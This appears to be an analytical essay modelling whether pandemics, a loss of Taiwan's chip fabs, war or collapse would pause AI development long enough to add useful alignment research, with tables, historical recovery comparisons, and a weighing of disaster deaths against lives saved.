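In the cases below, *H* is four years, roughly matching the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no slowdown.

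| Case | *T* | *a* | *C* | *b* | Delay to dangerous AI | Gain in alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year pause, most alignment research stops | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 years | 0.2 years |
| Ten-year pause, most alignment research continues | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Two-year pause, nearly all alignment research stops | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 year | −0.9 years |

In the first case, researchers do 1.5 years of work during the pause, then lose 0.9 years to catch-up and 0.4 years to the weakness of their field. Dangerous AI arrives four years late, but alignment gains about ten weeks of work. In the third case, dangerous AI also arrives later than it would have without the pause, but alignment researchers have done less work by then than they would have otherwise.

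The next table starts from the first case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Gain in alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.8 to 2.7 years |
| *T* | 2 to 10 years | −0.7 to 1.7 years |
| *C* | 2 to 0 years | −0.7 to 1.1 years |
| *b* | 0.7 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.5 years |
| *H* | 8 to 2 years | −0.2 to 0.4 years |

The share of alignment research that continues matters most, followed closely by the length of the pause. For alignment to break even, 26% of the research must continue in the five-year case and 65% in the two-year case.

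This share has varied widely in the past. Scientists' research time fell by about a quarter in April 2020, while Iran's output of papers fell by three-quarters after its revolution and China's fell almost to nothing. Alignment may be more exposed than most fields. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* says that AI experts are heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and that losing thousands of them could set AI back by years. Many alignment researchers live in the same two places and often work for the same companies.

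The rate after the pause could also rise above its old level. If the disaster frightened governments into paying for more safety research, so that *b* was 1.25, the gain in the first case would be 1.25 years instead of 0.2.

### If later work counts for more

The formula treats all years of alignment work as equal, which favors early pauses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that later work may be worth more because researchers become more confident that the systems they study resemble the one that will be dangerous, and because more capable models understand instructions better. AI assistants should also make researchers more productive.

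Suppose that a year of work after the pause is worth *k* years of work during it. The gain, measured in years of the less valuable kind, becomes

*aT* − *k*(*bC* + (1 − *b*)*H*)

With *k* at 2, the first case changes from a small gain to a loss of 1.1 years. The ten-year case still gains 4 years and would break even only if *k* reached 6. The two-year case loses 2.2 years.

This correction may be too large. Catch-up would probably be fastest just after the pause, so it might remove early years, when AI was not yet much help. Theorists may also need years of slow thought that they can't compress into the final months. But for a pause of five years or less, a small gain becomes a loss if later work is even modestly more valuable than earlier work.

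### How much would AI developers catch up?

People who oppose pauses often expect AI to leap forward afterwards, because chips would have improved in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It found only one case in which something external halted progress and growth was faster after the halt than before it.

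That case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the old trend. Jet engines had improved during the gap because air forces and airlines wanted them, and racing cars were a negligible part of the market. AI developers, by contrast, are among the main buyers of the best chips. If they stopped buying, chips would probably improve more slowly too.

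AI Impacts adds that a ban can destroy the excitement a young technology depends on. Investors might return quickly after the ban ended, but engineers who had changed careers would take longer.

This is fairly good evidence that *C* would be small, though it concerns the performance of single technologies. World science did return to roughly its earlier path after both world wars. A second article, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, puts the answer somewhere between full catch-up and none, without saying where. The cause of the pause should matter too, since a pandemic that kept researchers at home while fabs kept running could leave a stockpile of new chips, unlike a war that destroyed the fabs.

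### Four disasters

The table applies the formula to four disasters, again with *H* at four years. Each cell gives the worst, middle and best value for alignment. The pause lengths come from historical recovery times and estimates for chipmaking, and the other inputs are guesses.

| Disaster | *T* (years) | *a* | *C* (years) | *b* | Gain in alignment work (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.95 / 1 | −0.6 / 0.3 / 1.6 |
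| Loss of Taiwan's fabs | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 0.5 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.95 / 1 | −0.6 / 0.8 / 2.7 |
| General war without collapse | 3 / 6 / 12 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1 | −2.3 / 0.5 / 6 |
| General collapse | 30 / 50 / 100 | 0 / 0.02 / 0.1 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | −3.6 / −1.5 / 10 |

Western science lost several months of new work to COVID-19 and might lose two years to a pandemic that killed a tenth of scientists, so the pandemic row runs from six months to two years. The pause could last longer if the pandemic caused a depression. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not return to their previous peak until the 1960s, although people still invented a great deal in the 1930s.

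The supply of AI chips might take one to four years to recover from the loss of Taiwan's fabs. Developers would keep their existing chips and go on improving their methods, so the equivalent pause would be shorter. Applying the formula to a slowdown requires a small adjustment to *a*. Suppose that for four years capabilities research runs at half speed, which delays AI by two years, and alignment research runs at 90% speed. Alignment researchers do 3.6 years of work while AI makes two years of progress, so they gain 1.6 years from a two-year delay. In this case *a* should be 1.6/2 = 0.8 rather than 0.9.

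The range in the war row assumes that the fighting damages every leading AI country. West German, Japanese and Soviet industry took three to six years after 1945 to regain its former output, and the war itself had lasted six years. AI research could continue during much of a war, so the low end of the range includes only the rebuilding.

The formula fits a collapse badly. Over a pause longer than a working lifetime, nearly everyone who now does alignment research would retire or die, so it is hard to say what 2% of the old rate would mean. The formula also assumes that earlier alignment work survives and that dangerous AI is still four years away once capabilities research restarts. Survivors who had to rebuild the whole field might take much longer than four years, which would give alignment researchers more time than the table shows.

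In the middle cases, the first three disasters add three to nine months of alignment work. That is similar to the two to nine months a leading company might spend on safety under Greenblatt's Plan C, but the company would choose when to use its lead and would have its best AI systems to help. Only the best case for Taiwan, war or collapse comfortably reaches the one to three years of Plan B. Kokotajlo thinks researchers working without AI might need more than a decade, which none of the first three disasters would provide even if everything went well.

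### Does the history carry over to AI?

The recoveries behind these estimates differ from an AI pause in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

German and Japanese firms could copy more advanced technology from abroad. AI developers would not have that option after a worldwide disaster, which suggests a longer delay.

Most of the measured recoveries were also in single countries. A war that spared even one country with a leading AI developer might barely delay frontier AI development.

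AI also changes much faster than the fields in the historical record. This has little effect on how long it takes to rebuild a power station or a fab, but it means lost progress can be recovered sooner. The speed also matters to alignment because a five-year interruption, though a small part of the history of chemistry, may be longer than all the time left before dangerous AI.

Trained AI models already do part of the work of AI research, and developers can copy the model files to another continent, which has no precedent in earlier recoveries. German universities took decades to replace their dismissed scientists because nobody could copy the expertise of people like Max Born. If developers still had their models and enough chips to run them, they might replace some of their lost engineers within days. Alignment researchers could use the same models if someone gave them the computing time.

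### Would war delay AI or speed it up?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* makes the most detailed case that war would delay AI. In 2023 it put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AI past that date at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of a delay from war. It put the chance of such a delay at 10% for pandemics and 5% for depressions, so the chance that at least one of the three causes a delay is about 40%. But it assumed that transformative AI would otherwise arrive near the end of that period, and advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower the odds substantially. Given AI's progress since then, that advice now applies to most readers.

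*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also expects a war over Taiwan to slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips, and notes that the war could start for reasons unrelated to AI. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* adds that a war between the United States and China would stop their trade and could lead to attacks on power grids, setting both countries back before anyone used nuclear weapons on cities.

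The 2026 war in Iran is a mild test of whether a war can pause AI development. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get around 30–40% of their electricity from gas. Epoch AI warned that a long conflict could indirectly reduce demand for AI and investment in it. But AI development continued, which shows that a war can make energy more expensive for chipmakers without causing a pause.

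Others expect war to speed up AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) notes that countries have built nuclear weapons in response to conflicts, from the Second World War to the rivalry between India and Pakistan. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 prices. War brings public money, a willingness to take risks and hostility that makes cooperation difficult, and the essay predicts that all three would apply to a race for AI.

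Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to save humanity by stopping AI. Most technological knowledge would survive, and the surviving powers would fear one another more, be keener to build powerful AI first, and put less effort into being careful. In this view, a war might delay AI and still make it more dangerous, because *b* would be low in the years that mattered most.

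The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a war can shrink the total supply of chips while increasing the share that goes to the leading AI project. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a simulation based on a fictional scenario, assumes that the American government would respond to an invasion by giving the leading company its rivals' compute, which would multiply that company's compute by 2.5. If compute normally doubles every year, this equals about sixteen months of growth. It would cancel most of the eighteen-month pause in the middle case for Taiwan and eliminate the gain to alignment.

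The bomb project is an imperfect precedent, though, because the United States built the bomb with intact factories far from the fighting. A government whose fabs and power stations were in ruins could declare AI its highest priority and still be unable to buy chips. War therefore seems more likely to speed up AI if the leading countries are preparing for it or fighting at a distance than if their data centres are being bombed.

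### Less room for caution

A war could also remove the lead that a careful developer would need to slow down. In the same simulation, the United States loses its supply of Taiwanese chips and China steals a leading American model. If progress depends on the square root of compute, an invasion in March 2026 cuts the American lead to three months, and one in November 2026 leaves it at eight months. If progress is proportional to compute, the March invasion leaves the two countries level. The simulation, written in 2025, optimistically assumes that China's compute would keep growing fivefold a year through the war. Without the theft, the United States keeps its lead in the square-root version. But the concern is reasonable, since a company three months ahead can hardly spend a year on safety without losing its lead.

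*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts little room for safety research if leaders come to see AI as decisive during a war. Governments would run secret projects, which would cut off alignment researchers outside them. The paper also predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, though it accepts that enough mutual sabotage could delay AI significantly.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a well-timed pause would help if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of the dangers, but leaders who have just fought a war are badly placed to do that. He also thinks a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some countries kept working in secret.

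### The disaster's own deaths

The disaster that causes an involuntary pause also does harm of its own. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a year of alignment work reduces risk by about one percentage point. If the risk is that all 8 billion people now alive will die, a one-point reduction saves 80 million lives on average.

In the middle case, a general war gains half a year of alignment work, which would save about 40 million lives. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, and the same share today would be 240 million people. A pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918 would kill a similar number, while the alignment work gained in the middle case for a pandemic would save about 20 million. On these figures, the disasters kill many more people than the extra alignment work saves.

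The comparison is closer if alignment work is more valuable than that guess. If each year of work is worth nearly seven points, the most generous reading of Greenblatt's estimates, the pause in the middle case for war would save about 270 million lives, slightly more than the war would kill. In the best case for war, six extra years of alignment work would save more people than the war would kill, even at one point a year. Neither calculation includes injuries, hunger or the years of poverty that follow a war.

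People who care mostly about future generations will give much more weight to a small reduction in extinction risk, but they also have to count the ways a disaster could add to that risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that war or poverty could make countries less able to cooperate and more willing to gamble on dangerous technologies, including AI. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a poorer world might have more time to reflect on new technology but fewer people free to do so, and finds it very unclear which effect is larger. It concludes that nobody should support catastrophes even if they did turn out to improve the distant future, because so many people care about preventing the immediate harm and there are other ways to make AI safer.
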